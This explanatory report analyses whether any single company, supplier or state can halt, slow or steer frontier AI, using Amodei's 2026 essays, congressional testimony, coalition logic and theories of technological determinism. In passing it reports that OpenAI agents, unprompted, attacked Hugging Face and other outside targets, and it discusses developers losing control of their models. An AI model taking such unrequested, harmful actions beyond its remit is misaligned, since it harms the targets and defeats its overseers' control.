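# Can any single actor control the course of AI development? What the claim means and how to test it

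## The claim that nobody can stop AI, and what is being claimed

A common claim in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is that nobody can stop it. This usually means that if one company or country gave up building more capable systems, others would build them anyway and the result would hardly change. Heads of AI companies and some of the legislators who oversee them make this claim. It matters in practice because nobody can fairly ask a company or government to do what it cannot do.

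Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the claim in full in January 2026 and returned to the subject twice that year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves once enough data and computation come together. He wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he argued, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody can enforce a stop. He did see room for "a slight moderation". Democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment,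 then use part of that lead to build more carefully.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face and other outside targets, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then limits on the rate of progress that companies in democracies would jointly set with government support, and then coordination with authoritarian governments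 as far as possible. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the evaluators. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, so the extra time would have been of little use. He was objecting to the value of a pause, which leaves open whether anyone could have brought one about.

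In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He added that the industry must "slow down enough" to get through the present stretch safely.

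Whether the three statements are consistent depends on how one reads a few words. The September plan could be the "slight moderation" of January, proposed with more urgency. But in January he had thought powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away, and in September he hoped that slowing down might add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the wait is that short, a delay of a year or two is a substantial slowing. The reasons he gave in November also don't fit the word "infeasible" well, since only the one about authoritarian states concerns feasibility. The other two are reasons for not wanting a stop. "We would stop" can only refer to Anthropic's own work, which he evidently thinks Anthropic can end.

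His company's conduct does not settle the matter. In early November, ABC News reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). At the end of the month, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed a training run (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

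### Legislators, governments and a dissenter

The claim was common in Washington well before these essays. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators kept adopting, one of which was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chip company Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the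 situation to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers.

Dally and Blumenthal made different claims. Dally was talking about methods and programs that already exist, and he could be right about those even if nobody ever trained a more capable model. Blumenthal was forecasting what developers would do next, and his reason was a lack of rules, which the Senate has some power to remedy. Leach thinks the belief in inevitability made the senators' work easier by letting them pass over problems that would otherwise have called for difficult legislation. She also points out that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. The two descriptions are compatible if regulation would stall AI in the United States but not elsewhere, and Dally did speak of preserving the American lead. Leach's method shows who used the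 idea of inevitability and for what purpose, but it cannot be used to establish whether the idea is true. Not all the witnesses shared it. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both signed an open letter in 2023 calling on every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown. When reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to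 NDTV Profit in *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, and *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) presented the ministry's statement as an answer to that demand.

In these statements, neither Trump nor the ministry claimed that slowing down is impossible. Trump said he did not want to lose the lead, and the ministry rejected the spirit in which Americans were discussing the matter. Trump's view is also not the only one in Washington. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip export controls.

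Some writers reject the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Karpf argues that new technologies follow the money, and that regulation changes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that law cannot affect the direction AI takes, but a weaker answer to the January argument, because a company that stopped on its own would change other companies' incentives only by leaving them its customers. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It objects that certain circles treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do) as an axiom, and argues that not building it is an obvious, "though not easy", solution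 to the danger.

### Who builds frontier models, and from what

The word "frontier" here means the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Few companies work near it. Leach, following the research group AI Now, lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the most influential developers. These companies are not all independent of one another. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, and most smaller laboratories rent their computers from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *Китай отговори*, names Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies that Beijing supports.

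These companies train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, a computer processes an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Further training then shapes how the model behaves and teaches it to carry out tasks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks. Developers spend so much on pre-training because models improve predictably as their makers add computation and training tasks, a pattern that Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document.

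Computation requires specialised chips. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" of frontier models, though it campaigns for chip export controls and so has a reason to stress the point. Nvidia is the leading supplier of these chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would apply a new US rule that bars Chinese AI companies from using its chips remotely in third countries, WFTV reported in *The Latest*.

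The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity and cooling water. Leach cites an estimate that data-centre capacity under construction in North America, measured by the power it will draw, rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 a year later. All of this takes a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News. Skilled staff are scarce too. Karpf saw Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and wrote that its competitors were attracting top engineers with eight- or nine-figure pay.

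Ideas are also an input, but unlike the others, they can be copied with almost no effort once published. Dally's genie and Amodei's simple recipe both refer to ideas. People who have ideas in mind will find it easier to believe that nobody can stop AI than people who think first of chips and power stations.

People can copy a finished model if they have its weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish them, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and modify without the developer's permission. Publishing the weights does not give away the chips or staff that produced them, so someone with a copy may still be unable to train the next model.

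Writers on innovation call the path that all this work follows a technological trajectory. The economist Giovanni Dosi gave the term its standard sense in a 1982 article, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Kuhn had argued that scientists in a settled field share a paradigm, a common picture of which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Dosi held that engineers and firms similarly share a technological paradigm, which consists of a model of the technology, such as the microprocessor, and the problems that model raises, such as how to fit more computing capacity into less space. The trajectory is the steady run of improvements that comes from working on those problems. In present-day AI, the paradigm would be the large neural network that improves with more data and computation, and its standing problems include how to build bigger clusters of chips and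 how to get a model to work longer without help.

Dosi's idea helps explain why a developer's departure might change so little: its rivals are working on the same problems in the same way. This report uses the term a little more broadly than Dosi's article does, to cover how fast capability grows, in what direction, and who has it.

### Control of a technology and control of a system

People who talk about "losing control of AI" usually mean a different risk, that an AI system might act against the wishes of the people who built or run it. The attack by OpenAI's agents was an example. According to Amodei, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

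The claim that nobody can stop AI is about whether any person or institution can determine what the others build. Developers' inability to control their own models is a separate problem, and either could exist without the other. Developers might have complete control of their models while no developer or state had the power to slow the race between them. Or one government might be able to shut down all frontier training and still face a model, already in use, that its makers could not restrain. People do not always make clear which problem they mean. The Associated Press reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", which could refer to either.

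The two problems are connected in the argument for slowing down, since fear of uncontrollable systems is a main reason for wanting control over the pace. They can also diverge. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named two great dangers: that humans lose control of AI systems, and that one person or company gains too much power. The second is close to the reverse of the claim that no single actor can control where AI goes, since anyone who fears it must think that some actor might gain such control.

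### Questions the sentence hides

"Nobody can stop AI" is short because it leaves out most of what one would need to know in order to check it.

- Which actor? Amodei's January argument covers a single company, whose work others would take over, and then all the companies in democratic countries together, whom authoritarian states would overtake. Neither case shows what the US government or a chip supplier could do alone.
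- Which outcome? David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium", as he told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate*. Amodei wants slower progress, and Karpf wants laws that change what companies find profitable. Someone could show that Krueger's moratorium is out of reach without having shown anything about the other two.
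- By when, and for how long? Even "nearly as fast" concedes that the others would arrive later. If they would need three more months, one company's decision to stop matters little. If they would need three years, it matters a great deal, at least to anyone who has a use for the time.
- At what cost? The leading companies could in theory slow their own work at any time, the Associated Press noted in *The problem with slowing down AI*, and what stands in the way is competition, profit and pressure from the White House. In the same report Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called a slowdown possible "in theory" but "highly unrealistic", given how much cooperation it would need between companies and between governments. Some of the costs would fall on everyone else: *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, warns that international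 restraint could concentrate power or give up ground to authoritarian regimes. People who think the price too high often say "cannot" when they mean "should not" or "will not".

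## What it means to control a trajectory

An actor has control over a stated outcome if it can bring that outcome about whatever other actors do. Anthropic, for example, can end one of its own training runs, and no rival can prevent it. An actor has influence if it can change the probability, date or form of an outcome but cannot guarantee it. If the whole industry slowed down after Anthropic asked it to, Anthropic would have had influence but not control, because the other companies could have refused. An actor here means a developer, supplier, investor or state that can choose and carry out a course of action as one unit.

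Social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, offers an exact version of the first definition. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg's *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) used effectivity functions to describe which members of a voting committee could together force or block a result. Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* later built a formal language, coalition logic, on the same idea.

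The definition needs a few symbols. N is the set of all actors, and G is any group of them, which may have only one member. W is the set of all outcomes that might occur, and X is some part of W, such as all the outcomes in which progress stops. The effectivity function E assigns to each group G a collection of such sets, written E(G). A set X belongs to that collection when the members of G can make sure that the outcome falls somewhere in X. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, gives the exact condition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

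X ∈ E(G) if and only if there is a p such that, for every q, o(p, q) ∈ X.

Here ∈ means "belongs to", p is a joint plan with one action for each member of G, q is any combination of actions by the actors outside G, and o is the rule that determines the outcome once everyone has acted. Game theorists call this alpha-effectivity. In coalition logic, [G]φ means that G can, in this sense, make the statement φ true.

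The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because G needs a single plan that works against everything the others might do. A weaker notion, beta-effectivity, reverses the order, so G needs only some answer to each thing the others might do. For example, a regulator might be able to ban only one of two training methods, while developers can use either. The regulator has beta-effectivity for a stop because it can ban whichever method the developers settle on, but it lacks alpha-effectivity because no single ban works against both methods. Beta-effectivity is enough for a regulator that can wait to see what developers do and then act before they change methods. A regulator that has to legislate first needs alpha-effectivity, which is what "control" means from here on.

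Effectivity functions have two useful properties. First, a group that can secure X can also secure any set that contains X. Second, if a group G can secure X, the actors outside G cannot secure the opposite of X. We can therefore prove that an actor cannot stop AI by showing that the others can continue developing it without that actor. Amodei's January argument about a single company has this form.

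### One supplier and three labs

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, train frontier models, and all three labs need chips from one supplier, S. Each lab chooses whether to train, and S chooses whether to supply chips. The frontier advances if S supplies chips and at least one lab trains. Otherwise it halts. The set of actors is N = {S, A, B, C}, and the set of outcomes is W = {advance, halt}. Four actors with two choices each give 16 combinations, and 7 of these produce an advance.

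Lab A cannot secure a halt, because S might supply and B might train. It cannot secure an advance either, because S might withhold. A can guarantee only that one of the two outcomes will occur, which is true whatever A does. S can secure a halt by withholding, so it has a veto, which is one actor's ability to prevent an outcome without help. The three labs can secure a halt if they all refuse to train, so they are a blocking coalition, a set of actors who can prevent an outcome by acting together.

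| Group | Can it guarantee a halt? | Can it guarantee an advance? |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | No | No |
| Two labs | No | No |
| All three labs | Yes | No |
| S alone | Yes | No |
| S and at least one lab | Yes | Yes |

A single lab's decision could matter a good deal if the other labs happened to have stopped, so this table seems wrong to give the lab no more power than a passer-by. The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, though it is now named after John Banzhaf. An actor's raw index is the share of all possible combinations of the other actors' choices in which that actor's own choice decides the outcome.

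For lab A, the other actors are S, B and C, whose choices can combine in eight ways. In four of these, S withholds, so A's choice makes no difference. In three more, S supplies and at least one of B and C trains, so the frontier advances with or without A. A decides the outcome only in the remaining combination, where S supplies and neither B nor C trains, so its index is 1/8. B and C each have the same index. For S, the other actors are the three labs, whose choices can also combine in eight ways. S decides the outcome in every combination except the one where no lab trains, so its index is 7/8.

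Each lab therefore has some influence but no control. S controls whether there is a halt, yet its index is below 1 because its choice makes no difference when no lab is training. A high index does not guarantee control either. In a simple majority vote among three people, each person is decisive in half of the combinations of the others' votes, but none can determine the outcome alone.

These fractions give every combination the same weight, as if each actor tossed a coin, but labs don't decide that way. If each actor independently goes ahead nine times in ten, A is decisive with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9 per cent, and S with a probability of 99.9 per cent. If instead B and C would follow A's example, A's decision determines the outcome whenever S supplies, although A still has no control because B and C remain free to do otherwise. So one lab's influence could be almost nothing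 or very large under the same rules, depending on how the other labs respond to it.

The model also relies on three simplifying assumptions. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies them in Pauly's framework and constructs a logic without them. They are that every group always has some action available, that any action open to one group can be combined with any action open to another, and that the actions of all the actors together determine a single outcome. Frontier development fits none of these perfectly. A lab that has closed has no actions left, a lab without chips cannot choose to train, and a training run that everyone supports may still produce nothing better than the last model. The example avoids the second problem by letting a lab choose "train" even when S withholds, in which case the training fails.

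### From "no single actor" to "nobody"

No single lab in the example can halt progress, but the labs can halt it if all three stop. "No single actor can halt AI" is a claim about groups with one member. It means that for every actor i, the set {halt} is not in E({i}). "Nobody can halt AI" excuses everyone only if it is true of every group G, including the group of all the actors. The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse, because the first leaves out blocking coalitions.

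Between 1958 and 1973, the Council of the European Economic Community needed 12 votes to adopt a proposal from the Commission. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses this case to show that no country could pass a proposal alone, while France, Germany and Italy could do so together. No country could block a proposal alone either. If only Germany voted against one, the other five had 13 votes and could pass it, but if Belgium joined Germany, the other four had only 11. Luxembourg had a Banzhaf index of zero, meaning its vote never changed the result on these proposals, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never reach exactly 11 without it.

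Inferring "no group can control AI" from "no single actor can" is safe as a general rule only if one actor already has complete control, which is the reverse of the intended conclusion. This follows from a theorem by Pauly: if everything that the actors can secure together is something that one of them could already secure alone, then one actor is a dictator, whose choices settle the outcome regardless of what the rest do.

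A more charitable reading of "nobody can" is that the three labs form a blocking coalition in theory but could never assemble it in practice. The theory assumes that a joint plan is available as soon as each member has an action to contribute. Real labs would also have to agree on the plan, trust one another to keep to it and stay within competition law. A speaker may reasonably think these obstacles are too great, but that position needs evidence about agreements between labs, and showing that each lab is weak on its own doesn't provide it.

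### Who counts as one actor

The example assumed that each lab was a single actor. Suppose instead that a government has the authority to order all three labs to stop, and that they obey. The government and S are then the only actors, and each has a veto because it can halt progress alone. Previously only S had one, yet nobody has gained or lost a chip, a machine or an engineer. If the government has authority over A and B but C operates in another country, C keeps training after the order. The government then has no veto unless it can also give orders to S. Whether real states have this kind of authority over real labs and chip suppliers is an empirical question.

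With the three labs under one command, the index also changes, from 7/8 to 1/2, because S is now decisive in one of two cases. Yet S can still do exactly what it could before. Figures for influence therefore depend on how one divides the world into actors, and comparing two figures means little unless both use the same division.

Companies also don't always act as single actors. The directors of lab A can end a training run, but they may be unable to stop their researchers from resigning and founding a fourth lab, D. Once D can train, A, B and C no longer form a blocking coalition, and each lab's index falls from 1/8 to 1/16. S keeps its veto, and its index rises to 15/16. States are divided as well. An order to stop training might need a president to issue it, a legislature to fund its enforcement and courts to uphold it.

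So the same organization can be one actor for one purpose and several for another. A lab is one actor when it ends a training run on its own computers, because nobody inside it can continue the run once the directors have cut off the machines. It is not one actor when it tries to keep its researchers' knowledge out of frontier work. The claim that "no company can stop" may therefore be false if stopping means ending a training run, but true if it also means keeping that knowledge out of frontier work.

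### Halting, slowing and steering

A halt ends frontier progress, a slowdown lowers its rate, and steering changes its direction or its safeguards, whatever the rate. Suppose that in the example, with chips from S, lab A would reach some level of capability in January, B in April and C in July, and that none of them can go any faster. If only A stops, B still reaches that level in April, so A can delay progress by three months but cannot halt it. If B stops and A does not, there is no delay. A and B together can cause a delay of six months. S can cause a delay for as long as it withholds chips, and the three labs together can do so for as long as they all stay stopped. The delay from A stopping alone would be shorter than three months if B could speed up by hiring A's staff and taking over its chips.

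Anyone who can secure a halt can also secure a delay of at least any given length. This follows from the first of the two properties above, because a halt means the level never arrives. The converse is false, as A shows. A proof that no company can halt AI would therefore leave open whether one could slow it, but a proof that no company can delay it by even a month would also show that none can halt it.

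A halt also has to last. Pauly distinguishes local effectivity, the power to make something true at the next step of a process, from global effectivity, the power to keep it true at every step. S may be able to stop progress this year but lose that power next year if a second supplier opens a factory. A coalition of labs can block progress only until a member leaves or a newcomer catches up.

Steering is a separate power from stopping, as an example from Pauly shows. Six people, numbered 1 to 6, must decide on a law with two possible versions. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a subcommittee, which chooses by majority the version to put forward. All six then vote on it, and member 1, who chairs the body, breaks ties. If they reject the proposal, it goes back to the subcommittee, with no limit on how often this can happen. Members 1, 4 and 5 can pass or block any law, since they have half the votes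 and the chair's tie-break, but they cannot choose the version because only one of them sits on the subcommittee. Members 2, 3 and 4 can ensure that any law that passes is the version they want, but they cannot get it passed or stop the full body from accepting what they propose.

In AI, a chip supplier S has blocking power similar to that of the coalition of 1, 4 and 5. S can announce that it will sell only to labs that adopt certain safeguards, and if it can verify compliance, it can prevent the frontier from advancing without them. But the labs may refuse the terms, so S cannot guarantee that the frontier will advance with the safeguards in place. S can use its veto to bargain over safeguards, but the outcome also depends on the labs.

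The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a similar limit on ability, described by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Anyone can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can reliably pick a red one. Similarly, S and lab A can together guarantee a more capable model, but they may be unable to guarantee which capabilities it will have, because researchers often cannot predict this before training.

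The power to accelerate is different again. Suppose that S sells chips to anyone who pays, so its choice doesn't affect the outcome. Each lab can then guarantee an advance by training, but it can't guarantee a halt, which requires all three labs. A lab's Banzhaf index doesn't reflect this asymmetry. It is 1/4, because a lab's choice changes the outcome in only one of the four combinations of the other labs' choices, when neither of them trains. If the frontier works like this, "no single company can control the course of AI" is only half true. Any company able to reach the next level can ensure that somebody reaches it, so no group that leaves out one of these companies can secure a halt.

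### Unable and unwilling

The discussion so far covers only what actors could bring about if they chose to, and Pauly expressly leaves aside what they would prefer. The core is one way to include preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on power in games defines it as the set of outcomes that no group is both able and willing to overturn. Suppose that S and all three labs want the frontier to advance. Then an advance is in the core, even though S could end it at any moment. An observer who saw that nobody stopped the advance could not tell from this alone whether anybody was able to.

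It is unfair to blame companies for carrying on if they cannot stop, but that excuse fails if they merely do not want to. Estlund (2011) examines excuses of this kind in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do, but he proposes a demanding test of inability. On this test, people can do something as long as they would tend to succeed if they tried and kept trying. Someone who draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack by luck did not have the ability to do it. A man too uncaring ever to help his neighbour still has the ability to help, because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

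Estlund also considers people who cannot bring themselves to act. His examples include parents whom Plato's ideal state would require to hand over their infants, and someone who could save lives by crossing a high glass bridge but is too frightened to try. He holds that such people may be able to do what they cannot will themselves to do. Fear may excuse the person at the bridge from blame, but in his view it does not cancel the requirement to cross.

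Other philosophers dispute this. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The man would succeed if he chose to take one, but Lehrer says he is unable to touch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities accepts that the case shows psychological obstacles can remove an ability, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. David Wiens, in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*, uses Estlund's own account of ability to argue that a failure of motivation can limit what justice demands if the person has tried in good faith to overcome it. Estlund defends his original argument in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Southwood thinks that Estlund's argument fails but that its failure points Estlund towards a better one.

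A lab that has borrowed heavily might be able to stop training only by going bankrupt, because its lenders expect income from the next model and its customers would leave for a rival within months. If its chief executive says that it cannot stop, this could mean several things, and the prospect of bankruptcy is relevant to each in a different way.

If the chief executive means that the lab cannot end its own training, the statement is false by Estlund's test. The directors could give the order, and the training would end if they did not withdraw it. This might bankrupt the lab, but they would still be able to do it. They may be unable to bring themselves to give the order, but that puts them in the position of the person at the glass bridge. A defender of the lab who prefers Wiens's view would have to show what the lab had done to get out of that position, such as asking lenders for more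 time, looking for income that did not depend on a new frontier model, or supporting a rule that would also bind its rivals.

The statement is more plausible if investors would dismiss the directors before the order took effect. The directors could then try, persist and fail, so they are unable to stop the lab. The lab itself may still be able to stop, since the directors and investors could stop it together. Under what Estlund calls the ability bridge principle, a society can meet a standard only if each person is able to do what this would require of them. If the principle also holds for companies, it doesn't show that the lab is unable to stop, because the directors can give the order and the investors can leave them in office. But the principle gives only a necessary condition. The directors and investors might each be able to do their part and still fail because neither side knew what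 the other would do.

Staying stopped is harder. After the bankruptcy, creditors would sell the lab's chips and perhaps its models, and the buyers might well start training again. The lab could ensure that training stops at the next step, but not that it stays stopped at every later step, because the lab would no longer exist. In this sense, bankruptcy does take away the lab's ability to keep training stopped.

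If the chief executive means that the lab cannot halt the frontier, the statement is true in the example, but bankruptcy is not the reason. Even a lab with unlimited money could not halt the frontier while S was supplying another lab that wanted to train.

The distinction also affects what outsiders can do about the lab's refusal. Estlund points out that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face. A law that stopped all three labs at once would remove the lab's fear of losing customers to a rival, and lenders who agreed to wait for repayment would remove its fear of insolvency. Such measures can change an unwilling actor's mind. They would not help a lab that lacked the power to halt the frontier, though a rule binding every lab might make that power unnecessary.

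What actors have done is imperfect evidence of what they can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities gives the examples of a good golfer who misses an easy putt she was able to make and a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once but cannot do so at will. Similarly, one failed attempt at a pause does not prove that pauses are impossible, and one successful pause does not prove that the same companies could repeat it. The entry also separates general ability from specific ability. A trained tennis player without a racquet or ball has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. A government that could pass a law against frontier training but has not done so is in much the same position. It may be unable to stop a training run tomorrow but able to pass the law and stop one next year.

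### Nine readings of the claim

The table lists nine claims that people might be making when they say nobody can stop or steer AI, and gives the verdict on each in the example where S supplies or withholds chips. One year stands for whatever delay a speaker would consider substantial.

| Reading | The claim in full | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One developer, halt | For every developer, there is no course of action by which that developer alone can end frontier progress, whatever the others do. | True |
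| 2. Some developers, halt | For every group of developers that leaves out at least one developer able to continue, there is no joint course of action by which the group can end frontier progress, whatever the others do. | True |
| 3. One actor of any kind, halt | For every developer, supplier, investor or state, there is no course of action by which that actor alone can end frontier progress, whatever the others do. | False, because S can |
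| 4. Any group, halt | For every group of actors, including all of them together, there is no joint course of action by which the group can end frontier progress, whatever any others do. | False, because S can, and so can the three labs together |
| 5. One developer, slowdown | For every developer, there is no course of action by which that developer alone can delay frontier progress by more than a year, whatever the others do. | True, because A can secure three months at most |
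| 6. One actor of any kind, slowdown | For every developer, supplier, investor or state, there is no course of action by which that actor alone can delay frontier progress by more than a year, whatever the others do. | False, because S can |
| 7. One actor of any kind, steering | For every developer, supplier, investor or state, there is no course of action by which that actor alone can ensure that the frontier advances in the direction or with the safeguards it has chosen, whatever the others do. | True, because S cannot make a lab train and no lab can make S supply |
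| 8. No influence | For every developer, and for every combination of choices by the others, frontier progress would be the same whether or not that developer stopped. | False, because each lab is decisive in one combination out of eight |
| 9. Unwilling | There is at least one group of actors that could end frontier progress or delay it by more than a year, but no group that could do so will. | Depends on what S and the labs want |

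## Technological inevitability: the theories and the historical record

In the example of one chip supplier and three labs, the outcome depended on what the four chose. Technological determinists hold that, over a long enough period, such choices make little difference to a technology's path. They disagree about what drives technology along that path and how long it takes for individual choices to stop mattering.

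### Fixed stages and autonomous systems

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology advances through a fixed sequence of stages. He wrote that a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. Inventors have to follow this order because they are limited by the knowledge of their time and by what its industry can make. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. A new machine also requires many other industries to adapt their products, which they can do only once a society has accumulated enough capital.

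As evidence, Heilbroner noted that different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology makes few sudden leaps (nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can predict the general shape of technology decades ahead. He did not consider this proof, because one stage may follow another without having needed it.

Heilbroner's theory covers centuries and fixes the order of the stages but not their speed. He expressly declined to offer timetables, and he limited the claim to societies that want to develop productive technology. If the sequence is fixed, then when one AI developer stops, whoever continues will reach the same next step. But because the theory doesn't specify how soon, it doesn't support Amodei's claim that others would get there "nearly as fast".

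Heilbroner also allowed that societies can influence technology. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method became established only in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He thought technology seems to run by itself mainly in one period of history, when markets and science drive it forward and the public bodies that might guide it are still rudimentary. If he was right, better institutions could give people more control over technology.

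In his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea that technology has escaped human direction, without claiming that machines have wills. He stressed a mechanism he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. Those who run a large technical system look for new missions to suit their equipment, try to influence the bodies that regulate them, and promote the needs the system serves. For instance, a company with more data centres than it can use might try to persuade its customers that they need more AI.

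Reverse adaptation happens over decades, as a society comes to depend on a system. Any one actor can still refuse to take part, but fewer will want to, because the system has helped shape what they think they need. So Winner's mechanism affects actors' willingness to stop more than their ability to. It is also hard to test, since a company that meets a demand can look much like one that created it.

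### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought determinists and their critics were describing different periods in the life of a technology. People can shape a technical system while it is young. As it grows, it gains what he called momentum, because factories, trained staff, investors and suppliers come to depend on it continuing in the same direction.

Hughes introduced the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the company BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. BASF expanded its plants for the war, and afterwards it had too little work for its engineers and equipment, which were suited to high-pressure chemistry. The engineers used the same methods to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By that time BASF was part of the IG Farben combine, and cheap oil had made the petrol unprofitable.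 In December 1933 IG Farben signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes argued that the combine's long commitment to the process helps explain why it signed.

Momentum builds up over decades, so how much one actor can do depends on when they act. Early on, an actor may be able to redirect a system alone, but later they have to change many parts of it at once. Hughes thought this was still possible. American carmakers turned to smaller, more economical cars after the 1973 oil embargo, when fuel prices, regulation and customers' preferences all pushed them in that direction. In AI, the data-centre construction that Leach describes adds momentum. Every new site makes a halt more expensive and gives its owners and their lenders a reason to oppose one, but this does not show that a halt has become impossible.

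### Competition as a filter

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for determinism in a 2015 article, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and the institutions they build around them. Those whose choices bring wealth and military strength conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into imitation. As this repeats, the technologies that help societies compete become widespread, even if nobody planned it and many people disliked them.

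How quickly a country falls behind after refusing a technology depends on the size of the advantage the technology gives. Suppose that two countries start with equal economies, and that the one that adopts the technology grows by 3 per cent a year relative to the one that refuses it. After t years, the refuser's share of their combined output is 1/(1 + 1.03^t). That share is 43 per cent after ten years, 19 per cent after fifty and 5 per cent after about a century. With a relative advantage of 50 per cent a year, it would fall to 5 per cent in just over seven years.

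The filter also weakens when there is less competition. The Tokugawa rulers of Japan, who had few foreign rivals to fear, tightly restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians dispute how far the restrictions went. American warships ended the country's isolation in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

Under adaptationism, one actor can decline a technology, but the theory predicts that this actor will be worse off and that others will end up with the technology anyway. This prediction requires at least one capable actor to adopt the technology. If everyone able to develop it refuses, nobody gains a competitive advantage from it, so the theory does not rule out a blocking coalition, though it suggests why one would be hard to maintain. The prediction also requires the technology to benefit whoever adopts it, and a weapon that its owner cannot control might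 not.

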